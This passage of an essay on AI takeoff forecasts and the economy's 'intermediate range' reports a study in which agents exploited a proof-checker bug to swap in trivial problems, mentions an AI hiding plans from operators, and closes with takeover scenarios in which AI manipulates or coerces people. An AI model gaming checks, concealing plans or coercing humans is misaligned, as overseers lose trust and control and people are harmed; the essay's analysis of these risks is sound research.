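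Uneven skills could also lengthen this period. Alexander suggests that AI may beat experts in a particular contest because it is vastly better at some parts of the work, while still making absurd mistakes at others. To reach genius, it would have to become strong at every part. But unevenness could also shorten the period, because the first human-level AI will already be far above people at many tasks and only its weakest skills would need to catch up.

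AI has progressed very fast on tasks with clear answers. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete with 50% reliability, based on how long they take skilled humans. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours by May 2026. It therefore doubled every four to five months. At that pace, it would reach a full working year of 2,000 hours in about three more years.

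Even if the human range is narrow, AI could overtake every individual genius and still be far from the ASI that Genewein and colleagues describe, which has to outperform tens of thousands of experts working together. Whether AI could close that gap quickly depends mostly on the other two premises.

### Whether AI research can accelerate itself

In the research formula used earlier, technology grows at a rate proportional to *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. Suppose AI does all the research, *R*, and the technology, *A*, is the efficiency with which its software uses computing power. Doubling *A* then doubles the number of AI researchers that a fixed amount of computing, *C*, can support. Research effort becomes *C* × *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to

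*C*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Progress accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*. With a *λ* of 0.6 and a *β* of 0.4, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took a year, efficiency in the model would become infinite in under eight years. If the values were swapped, each doubling would take 15% longer than the one before, and the tenth would take three and a half years.

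*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes from historical data that this feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the whole economy. It includes a technological loop, in which advances in one field of research help others, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than diminishing returns. In money terms, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, this means each dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

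In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which the model's output becomes infinite. Even modest automation outside software could therefore help produce an explosion. The result can't be used to predict when superintelligence will arrive, since the simulation assumes that AI can already do all software research.

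Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how close AI is to accelerating itself without more workers or computing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimated that this would require a one-point rise in the index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. In September 2026 they put the actual gain at about 9% since the launch of coding agents, though it was rising. They call the calculation rough, and it relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

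A report from METR in November made the threshold look closer. According to Lifland and colleagues, it estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The acceleration does not show that the process can sustain itself, because Anthropic's computing power was growing too. Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but now thinks that more computing for experiments probably explains some of the speed-up (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026).

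Experiments could also slow research. If new ideas in AI are useful only after large tests, a million AI researchers with today's computers might spend most of their time waiting for computer time. Alexander admits that nobody knows how research progresses when there is far more talent than computing power. Extra computers don't remove every delay either. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects to the simplest models because researchers cannot do all their work at the same time. Ten three-month experiments that each depend on the previous one take two and a half years, however many researchers there are.

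Ord shows that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time, which is how long one AI system takes to produce the next, quickly approaches zero. If the first generation took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of generations would fit into a year. But if no generation could take less than a month, the first three would take ten and a half months, and after that there would be only 12 a year.

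Growth could still be extremely fast without a singularity. In one of Ord's examples, capability *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A* × log *A*. If it went from 10 to 100 in one period, it would reach 10,000 in the next and 100 million in the one after. So although a limit on generation time is a good reason to doubt an infinite explosion, it is only a weak reason to expect AI to remain between human level and superintelligence for decades.

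Ord also notes that models like that of Davidson and colleagues describe AI labour becoming cheaper, not AI becoming more intelligent. AI systems could help with both, so the models may understate how fast AI could progress. But the models don't show how many extra researchers it would take to make a system more intelligent, which matters most for when superintelligence would arrive.

### Four routes past human level

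AI might become superintelligent even if it never sped up its own research much. Google DeepMind published *From AGI to ASI* in June 2026. A later revision, which cites results from that autumn, describes four routes to superintelligence that AI could take at the same time.

The first is to keep increasing computing power, data and model size. Nobody knows how far capability would keep rising with scale. But Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level AI systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to superintelligence.

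Another route is a new kind of AI, such as a different architecture or training method. Steven Byrnes gives the most extreme version of this view in *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks large language models will never become superintelligent, but that a more brain-like design could do so with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work after it first looked impressive. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, which implies millions of person-years. His main evidence is the human cortex, a fairly uniform learning system that people used to invent farming, science and computers without it being redesigned for each. The brain shows that such a design is possible, but not that engineers could improve their first working version so quickly.

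AI systems could also become superintelligent as a group. Companies can already solve problems that no employee could solve alone, and a company made of AI systems would communicate more easily. For example, an AI chief executive could talk to every worker. But human groups benefit partly from their members' different skills, so it is unclear how much a group of near-identical systems would gain from working together.

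The last route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop better AI. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI systems could write better code, save solutions for later systems to learn from, or divide their work more efficiently and use the resources this frees to run more specialists. They think the process could accelerate explosively, fade quickly or fall anywhere in between.

Progress on one route would help the others, so a long stay would require something that slowed all four. Genewein and colleagues list seven possible frictions:

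| Friction | How it could slow AI | What could counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of data | Good training material runs out | Simulations, self-play and data that AI generates |
| Rising demand for resources | Money, chips or energy cannot grow fast enough | Income from AI, greater efficiency and more construction |
| Limits of neural networks | Today's methods cannot reach AGI | Improved or entirely new methods |
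| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | AI researchers that are cheaper and choose better experiments |
| Abstraction barrier | AI cannot form new concepts from raw data | Larger groups of AI systems, or learning by interacting with the world |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can reliably score superhuman work | AI that helps to create tests and check results |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Economic and military competition |

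Growth in computing power could make up for research getting harder for some time. Improving computer chips at the historical pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute grew tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after little more than a year. That growth rate includes increased spending on hardware. With a constant budget, it would take just under two years, which is still much faster than training human researchers.

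The abstraction barrier is more speculative. Suppose developers trained a model on as much text as today's models use, but the text reflected only pre-Newtonian science. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that the model could work out general relativity. If they are right, AI might have to discover new concepts through physical experiments, and physical processes would limit how fast it could do so. A large group of such systems could still surpass human organisations by using existing concepts faster and better.

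AI agents have already exploited flaws in how their work is evaluated. In one study, agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others did the same. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. An AI system that improved itself by training on results from such a checker could become better at exploiting the checker without becoming better at mathematics.

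### Forecasts of the stay

Alexander's forecasts allow for AI to remain between human level and superintelligence either very briefly or for many decades. Each forecast starts from AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

| Time from human-level AI until… | 25% chance of less than | 50% chance of less than | 75% chance of less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
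| AI could advance technology by a century in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | No estimate |

He gives no upper figure for the last row because he thinks other changes would by then have made the idea of diffusion obsolete. Superintelligence, as most people use the word, falls somewhere between the first two rows, so his median estimate for how long AI would remain between human level and superintelligence is between four and ten years. But he gives a 25% chance that AI would take more than 50 years to reach the higher of those two rows. His reason is that inventors usually need many people to use and adapt one generation of technology before they can develop the next.

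In the scenario Alexander considers most likely, human-level AI arrives in 2031 and has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. AI that could compress a century of progress into a year appears in laboratories around the same time, and economic growth becomes explosive soon afterwards.

The AI Futures Project now expects much earlier dates than it did in August, when its forecasts had barely changed (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In the group's next update, in November, all the forecasters thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work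 before 2028, which implies that the two milestones could be less than a year apart.

METR's report was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their earlier model had put the chance of such a large speedup by November below 4%. Several simple extrapolations gave dates for the AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027. These methods support one another less than they seem to, because many use data from the same company.

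*AI 2027* described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which would stretch that step from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, further data had raised the figure to about 75%. Forecasts that change this much in nine months should have wide margins of error.

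Most forecasters, however, have underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that only the leaders of AI companies had generally been too optimistic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several people who shortened their forecasts after METR's report, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. This record is a good reason to take early dates for human-level AI seriously, but it is weaker evidence about how long AI would then take to reach superintelligence, since no general AI has yet made that transition.

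Tadepalli's main objection concerns the same gap in the evidence. METR studied the automation of AI research, and its findings are weak evidence of whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon surpass experts in every other field. AI might need data from hospitals, factories or courts that no amount of AI research could produce. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that AI could improve rapidly at narrow research tasks but more slowly at the broader tasks that matter to the economy.

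Cotra expects superhuman AI researchers to solve much of this problem. On Planned Obsolescence, she predicts that AI research will reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity (where AI systems matter more to the research than people do) roughly two years later, and supremacy within another year. She thinks the resulting systems could learn new skills, including controlling robots, from orders of magnitude less data than current systems need. If so, they could learn a trade from a small amount of experience, and Tadepalli's bottleneck would not last long.

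Her sequence is slower than the one in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, which she wrote earlier with the journalist Kelsey Piper. Cotra and Piper thought that a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its staff might multiply its workforce 100,000-fold and develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. The newer sequence also extends beyond research. AI would still have to spread to mines, power plants and chip factories, and companies would have to build enough robots, before AI could be produced without people.

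### Fast capability and slow industry, or the reverse

A short stay at human level need not mean a short period of intermediate impact, because AI capability and industry can grow at different speeds. There are four combinations:

| | Industry expands slowly | Industry expands quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability rises quickly** | Superintelligence exists, but most of the physical economy changes at a familiar pace | Superintelligence directs an industrial explosion and may soon invent faster ways to build |
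| **Capability rises slowly or stalls** | AI spreads gradually, as electricity did | Human-level AI and robots run an economy that doubles every year or so |

Both combinations in the right-hand column can produce intermediate impact. Even if superintelligence arrived tomorrow and could design perfect robots, it would have to start with today's factories and power stations. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about six years to quadruple. Better designs and management could shorten that time, but the economy might still spend several years in the intermediate range while superintelligent systems lacked equipment. It would leave that range once those systems had developed and built something much faster, such as Binder's solar power system.

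Intermediate impact could last longer if capability stalled at human level, because rapid growth in Trammell and Korinek's models requires only automated production. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* likewise argues that feedback loops outside AI research could transform the world without superintelligence, but over 5 to 20 years rather than a few months.

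Physical limits would eventually stop such growth. After about nine doublings, industry's energy use would reach 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth. That would take nine years if the economy doubled annually, nearly 20 if it doubled every 26 months, and about 34 at 20% annual growth, the lower edge of the intermediate range. A stall in capability could therefore extend the period to a few decades, but not indefinitely unless growth also slowed.

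A stall would also be unlikely to last in an economy growing that fast. Each doubling of industry could provide more chips, laboratories and research money, which would reduce several of the frictions on the DeepMind list. AI would be more likely to stay at human level if the obstacle were one that extra resources could not remove, such as an inability to form new concepts or a limit on AI training that governments kept enforcing.

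## Why forecasts and debates leave out the intermediate range

An automated economy could spend a few years to a few decades in the intermediate range, but forecasters seldom describe it. Some have argued that this period will never happen or that nobody can say anything useful about it yet, which would be good reasons to leave it out if true. Others have overlooked it because of how they word surveys or which subjects they know best, neither of which affects whether it will happen.

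### Ordinary growth until the end

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, expects no intermediate stage. In September 2021 he wrote a running response to *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In the debate that followed, they disagreed about what the economy would look like just before AI became overwhelmingly powerful (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

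Christiano had proposed a test that counted a takeoff as slow if world output doubled over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling is almost exactly at the lower edge of the intermediate range. He described the opposing view as growth going from 3% a year to 3,000% "without stopping at 30%/year". Yudkowsky replied that this was not his view either. He expected growth to stay at about 5% until AI suddenly killed everyone, so it would never reach 3,000%.

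Before the catastrophe, Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep most of AI's benefits out of GDP. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, but companies then wait years for permission to sell it. Governments could raise world output enormously by opening borders and allowing more housing, but they choose not to. He sees no reason why they would let AI build the houses.

The other part of the explanation is that small improvements in AI can have very large effects. In a nuclear reactor, a chain reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, but grows without limit if the figure is 1.001. Chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of the machinery of a human brain, he argued, but far less than 10% of humanity's impact. An AI would also have a reason to wait until it could hide all of its plans from its operators, not just most of them, before acting.

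Christiano expected AI to become useful gradually in each field, match people, and then keep improving at a similar pace. If its impact was doubling about once a year at that point, it could not go from minor to overwhelming in a few weeks. He also thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build more factories, solar panels, robots and power lines. But he accepted that a sudden jump was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and later changed their minds.

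Some later evidence favours Christiano. He correctly predicted that poor coding assistants would slowly become good ones and greatly speed up programming well before any catastrophe. He also expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars, which Yudkowsky said was almost impossible under his own model. Nine cloud companies are now on course to invest more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, although Christiano was talking about research and most of this money is for data centres. Economic growth can't yet settle the argument, because both men expected ordinary growth at this stage.

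If Yudkowsky is right, the intermediate range will not exist, and forecasts have good reason to leave it out. But his view depends on AI going almost directly from the laboratory to something like nanotechnology, without first spending years building ordinary factories. That is possible, but the evidence for it is too weak to justify ignoring the slower path.

He also thought the stage would not matter even if it happened. He imagined chatbots that persuaded voters to accept open borders and more housing, which doubled world output in four years while developers were still working on AGI. He wrote that everyone would still die afterwards. His judgement that the stage is unimportant depends on his confidence in that outcome.

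### How gradual AI could cause a sudden jump in growth

Economic growth could jump even if AI improved smoothly. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, an online post, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. If the AI part starts out tiny and grows much faster than the rest, it will barely affect GDP until shortly before it makes up most of the economy.

One reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can fully replace human work and its output triples every year. World output first doubles in a single year when AI output grows from the same as human output to three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to match human output. Together with some ordinary growth, this more than doubled world output, so the economy passes Christiano's test.

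The result changes if AI grows faster. Suppose everything else produces 1 and grows by 3% a year, while AI produces *a* and its output is multiplied by *k* each year. The first one-year doubling begins when

1.03 + *ka* = 2(1 + *a*)

which gives *a* = 0.97 / (*k* − 2).

| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins, relative to everything else | Growth in world output over the previous four years | Passes Christiano's test? |
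|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 162% | 2.8-fold | Yes |
| 3-fold | 97% | 2.2-fold | Yes |
| 5-fold | 32% | 1.5-fold | No |
| 10-fold | 12% | 1.3-fold | No |

The dividing line is growth of a little more than threefold a year. The world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would fall in the top row. Effective compute, which also counts software improvements, has been growing about tenfold a year, which would fall in the bottom row. Nobody knows which of the two AI's economic output would follow more closely.

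In the bottom row, growth goes from 14% one year to 100% the next, which fails Christiano's test. But the economy could still remain in the intermediate range for years. In the formula, AI output keeps growing tenfold even when AI makes up nearly the whole economy, and real factories could not expand that fast. If Binder's estimates are right, growth would soon fall back to a doubling every year or two.

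History mostly fits Christiano's pattern. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found only two likely cases, both before 3000 BC. Even the Industrial Revolution followed a period of more moderate acceleration. But estimates of output in prehistory are little better than guesses, and there have been too few large accelerations to say much about the next one.

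### The case against a middle ground

In the guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give a different reason for leaving out the intermediate range. They think their view and the *AI 2027* view are each coherent but rest on incompatible ideas about how technology changes society, so anyone who combines parts of both risks "an internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They expect that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

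*AI 2027* describes a superintelligence that can overcome the obstacles to using it, while Narayanan and Kapoor think those obstacles would remain however capable AI became. This disagreement is a good objection to splitting the difference. A forecaster who expected a transformation in 2030 on the first view and in 2070 on the second could not simply predict 2050, which may be too early if the obstacles remain and is probably far too late if they don't.

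However, an intermediate forecast does not have to be an average of the extremes. Binder, for example, points to a separate cause, which is automated industry building more of itself. Unlike the scenario in *AI 2027*, this doesn't require superintelligence. Nor do existing companies have to learn new habits, as they do in Narayanan and Kapoor's account, because investors can build automated factories from scratch.

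Erdil and Besiroglu also show that someone can expect both slow progress in AI and very fast economic growth. In an April 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Besiroglu compared talking about an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Steam power mattered, but so did many other changes in the economy. He and Erdil expect AGI much later than *AI 2027* forecasts, but they think it could cause growth of 30% a year, far more than electricity ever did.

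Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a new factory needs planning permission, a grid connection and somebody to take legal responsibility for it, just as an old one does. This is a strong argument about when the range might begin and how fast growth would be, but it doesn't make Binder's account inconsistent. They also say themselves, in the guide to AI as Normal Technology, that a reader can accept their argument that AI will spread slowly without accepting their argument that people can keep it under control.

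More than one cause could lead to an intermediate level of impact, including a superintelligence that can't do more until factories are built. Even with this reply, someone who predicts that outcome without naming a cause can still be accused of just picking a midpoint.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that their view may already be the middle ground. They compare AI to electricity and say their expectations for its effect on work are at the more aggressive end of what economists think. They argue that people could call this scepticism only in Silicon Valley. Their view is in the middle if the extremes are no effect and superintelligence. But American incomes grew by only about 2% a year during electrification, so there is a wide range of possible growth rates between that and an economy that doubles every year.

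Their last argument is that looking further ahead is not useful. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, people could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but they could not have predicted electricity or computers. *What 2026 looks like*, a 2021 forecast by *AI 2027* co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, gives some recent support for this caution. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, it was remarkably accurate about the technology, but Kokotajlo has conceded that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

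That record is a good reason to distrust detailed stories about life in an automated economy. It is less of a reason to distrust Binder's calculations, because the amount of steel in a power station is much easier to estimate than how voters will react to robots. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they see no need to look further ahead because they reject a fast takeoff. Their short horizon follows from that forecast, so it isn't separate evidence for it. If progress is faster than they expect, there might be little time to start thinking about what comes next.

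They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance quickly, so a new model, however impressive, would not change their minds. Only evidence about AI's use in the world could refute their view. They plan to turn their project for testing AI agents into an early warning system that would detect when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields.

### The wording of surveys

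Experts who expect intermediate impact can't say so in a survey that has no answer to fit that view. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that even the slow scenario described very capable AI.

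In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can make a three-minute song as good as a major label's and book a family holiday as well as a good travel agent. Household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, though slowly and with occasional help. Respondents could not choose a scenario in which AI had hardly improved since 2025. Bouchard worried that calling this scenario "slow" would make it seem like the least progress anyone could reasonably expect, and so push every answer upwards.

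Connacher Murphy, one of the survey's designers, replied that the institute had asked which scenario matched best, so someone who expected less could still choose "slow". He added that some people thought AI had already reached that level. Events have since partly supported him. By May 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take people about 12 hours, though only half the time and on METR's tests rather than freelance jobs. The robots may take longer. When Bouchard wrote, forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect similar ones until mid-2032.

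Bouchard had a stronger objection to how the institute reported the answers. It had asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but presented the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance that it would happen. The two can differ, since a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. In December 2025 the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

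Wording can have much larger effects than this. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the same institute about the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but one in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. In another survey, asking when AI would be able to do all occupations, rather than all tasks, moved the median date by 69 years.

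For intermediate impact, the problem is at the top of the scale, where the rapid scenario is the highest option. Someone who expects human-level AI and someone who expects superintelligence would both have to choose it. The institute also told panelists to consider what AI could do and ignore how widely people would use it, so their answers can't show whether they expect industry to double every year. Murphy said the question was never meant to cover extreme possibilities, and that other questions in the survey, such as the one based on the Technological Richter Scale, covered a wider range.

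Economic scenarios can leave out the intermediate range in a similar way. The most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues model ends in 2030 and includes no improvement in robots, so it could not show an industrial explosion.

But missing answer options only partly explain the neglect of the intermediate range. When Karger and colleagues asked for growth forecasts, respondents could have written 20% or 50%, yet even economists who were told to assume rapid AI progress typically answered 3.5%. Better wording would show more clearly what experts believe, but it would not necessarily reveal more experts who expect intermediate growth.

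### The attention that software gets

People who do expect AI to transform the world have mostly studied software. In a January 2026 episode of Forethought's *ForeCast*, Davidson and MacAskill discussed why the industrial explosion gets only about 1% of the attention that the intelligence explosion does. They also discussed why the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software, so in their view a weak argument can't explain the difference in attention.

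Industry might have the stronger case because factories can double in number by building more of the same kind, whereas software improves only when somebody finds a better method.

The order of events probably explains part of the omission. Davidson and Hadshar argue in *The Industrial Explosion* that AI will automate cognitive work first. AI research tasks are less varied than physical ones, and people leave documents and meeting notes that AI can learn from. Data about physical work is expensive to collect, and robots have to deal with friction and messy surroundings. The same differences make software easier for researchers to study. They can test a new model within hours of its release, but they have no fully automated steel industry to experiment on.

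The order of events is a fair reason to study software first. It would also be a reason to leave out industry altogether if superintelligence arrived quickly and could replace today's factories with something far faster almost at once, but replacing them might take years. As *The Industrial Explosion* points out, industrial growth would in turn speed up AI, so a forecast that covers only software becomes less reliable the further ahead it extends.

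A gap of a hundred to one is hard to justify on these grounds, so most of it looks like neglect. The neglect may be starting to ease. Binder published his study in 2026, and Cotra and Lee spent much of their debate about self-sufficient AI on robots, mines and chip factories.

### The near-term and long-term camps

This neglect predates the current argument about *AI 2027*. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute described a similar gap in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020). He divided people who study AI's effects on society into "presentists", who care most about current and near-future AI, and "futurists", who care most about human-level AI and beyond. Presentists value certainty and urgency. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, for example, compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Futurists care more about how powerful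 AI could become and how much it could change.

Baum's medium-term AI hypothesis holds that there is an intermediate period that should matter to both presentists and futurists. Presentists might find it close enough to study, and futurists might care because decisions made then would shape what came later. One of his examples is autonomous weapons. AI at the time could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians, but medium-term AI might be able to, so anyone already worried about such weapons had a reason to look further ahead. He also warned that the medium term might instead be a "dead zone", too uncertain for presentists and too unimportant for futurists.

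Baum examined the hypothesis in four areas: governance institutions, collective action, corporate AI development, and the military and national security. He found some support for it, but the answer was unclear in parts of these areas. *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* is also mainly an argument about what the two camps ought to care about, given their values. Baum did not ask any presentists or futurists whether they agreed, and he acknowledged that their actual opinions would matter more if the aim was to bring them together.

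Baum's medium term also covers a different period from the intermediate range. He defined near-term AI as AI that already exists or has a clear path to being built, and long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. His medium term therefore ends when human-level AI arrives, about when the intermediate range is most likely to begin. His evidence can help explain why researchers overlook what lies between two camps, but it can't show that this range matters.

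The split between near-term and long-term camps explains some of the neglect but doesn't justify it, because the split comes from how researchers organise themselves. Baum cites a suggestion by Edward Parson and colleagues that academic disciplines may be partly responsible, since their methods lead researchers towards one camp or the other. Economics may be an example. Economists usually treat machines as capital that makes workers more productive, which fits most of today's software but not machines that replace workers entirely. Economists who have modelled full automation, such as Restrepo, and Trammell and Korinek, had to change that assumption first.

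The dead zone is a more serious possibility, because it would give both camps a reason to neglect the intermediate range, but only the presentists' reason seems likely to apply. Futurists could hardly dismiss an economy that doubled every year as unimportant. Presentists, however, might reasonably find it too uncertain to study until machines can do much more physical work than they do now.

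## What recognising the range changes for risk and policy

Naming the intermediate range is useful only if it changes someone's decisions. The clearest candidates are decisions about rival countries, because the value of a lead over them depends on how fast economies are growing.

### How a short lead becomes a large one

Take again the two equal countries, one of which reinvests everything and grows at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, while the other reinvests half and grows at 0.4. After *t* years the first is larger by a factor of

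*e*^(0.8*t*) / *e*^(0.4*t*) = *e*^(0.4*t*)

The first country's output is about 2.2 times the second's after two years and 7.4 times after five. After eleven and a half years, the first country produces 99% of their combined output. If the countries grew at 3% and 1.5% a year instead, the first would need about 55 years to reach 2.2 times the second's output.

Head starts also matter more. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a country that starts two years before another has four times its production.

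| Growth of the leading economy | Its advantage from a two-year head start | Time for an equal rival growing at half the rate to fall to half its size |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.06 times | 47 years |
| 20% a year | 1.4 times | 7.6 years |
| 30% a year | 1.7 times | 5.3 years |
| Doubling every year | 4 times | 2 years |
| Doubling every four months | 64 times | 8 months |

A government that expects 3% annual economic growth can take a decade to negotiate a treaty without falling far behind. If a rival's economy doubled every year, it could be 32 times its original size five years into the talks.

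Binder expects industrial capacity to become military power more directly than it does now. An automated arms industry would need no workers and its armies would need few soldiers, so a country with a small population could outgun a much larger one. In a podcast, Forethought's Davidson and MacAskill discuss why having double a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. That comparison fits an economy that grew by developing new technology. In Binder's central case, output doubles because a country has twice as many factories of the same kind, so it could make twice as many drones but no better ones. A smaller rival with nuclear weapons might still deter that country.

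### Whether one country could outgrow the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the leader in AI could come to dominate economically without attacking anyone. The argument relies on growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is starting output and *k* is a constant that is the same for every bloc. Suppose one bloc produces 60 and initially grows at 30% a year, while the other produces 40 and initially grows at 20%. After three years the first produces 600 and the second 100, so the first bloc's share of their combined output has risen from 60% to 86%. Its share reaches 99% just under four months later, shortly before the formula makes its output infinite.

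Steady growth would not increase a leader's share, even at a doubling every year, because two blocs growing at the same rate keep their shares. Within the intermediate range, a leader would need a head start, more investment or improving technology to gain share.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to do this alone, the other three-quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States might get there through its lead in AI, since Britain's position improved about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give America about 70%. The eightfold figure makes sense as a change in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3,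 since a 25% share cannot grow eightfold. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States were cut off from ASML, it would have to rediscover how to make the machines that print advanced chips. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. If output doubled every year, the leading country would recover in about 19 months, and it could lose less by separating gradually. It might also use the threat of leaving to negotiate better terms.

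Forethought finds copying the most convincing obstacle. Japan and China grew quickly in the 20th century by adopting technology that others had invented, and a rival can buy a robot and take it apart to copy it. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and manual workers are there. An American AI might teach a German company to build advanced robots in its existing plants in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made American companies richer.

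How hard it is to copy the leader's products depends on who else has advanced AI. If only the leader has it, foreign engineers have to study those products at human speed, and a design that takes a year to copy is a doubling out of date. If several companies sell similar AI to anyone, followers can copy about as fast as leaders invent.

There is also a political objection. If 51 of 100 equal partners could outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25, and people who foresaw this might refuse to start. Forethought doubts that this worry would stop a bloc with a shared ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent part of it from breaking away.

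Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. The most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also try. A lead could become permanent if the leader claimed most of the solar system's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches Earth.

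The doubling time matters even more for a single company. Forethought supposes that a company with a monopoly on the best AI has $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before a competitor catches up. To overtake the $400 trillion that everyone else owns in that time, its capital would have to double every month. At one doubling a year, it would need more than eight and a half years, even if nobody else built anything. Governments would therefore have more time to intervene in the intermediate range than beyond it.

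### Industry and the point of no return

AI systems that cannot keep a power station running would destroy themselves if they killed everyone. Cotra makes this point in Planned Obsolescence to explain why self-sufficiency matters for extinction risk. Whether AI systems control mines, factories and robots is therefore a separate question from how intelligent they are.

AI's dependence on people gives limited protection against an AI takeover. Cotra thinks AI might take control of the world while still needing humans for important physical jobs, because it could manipulate or coerce them. In Cotra and Lee's debate, she guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. If that number fell to a few thousand, prisoners or willing helpers might be enough.

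Such a takeover would not require superintelligence either. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they worked together. Rapid industrial growth would supply those resources. If ten million robots doubled in number every year, they would outnumber the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers in about eight and a half years.

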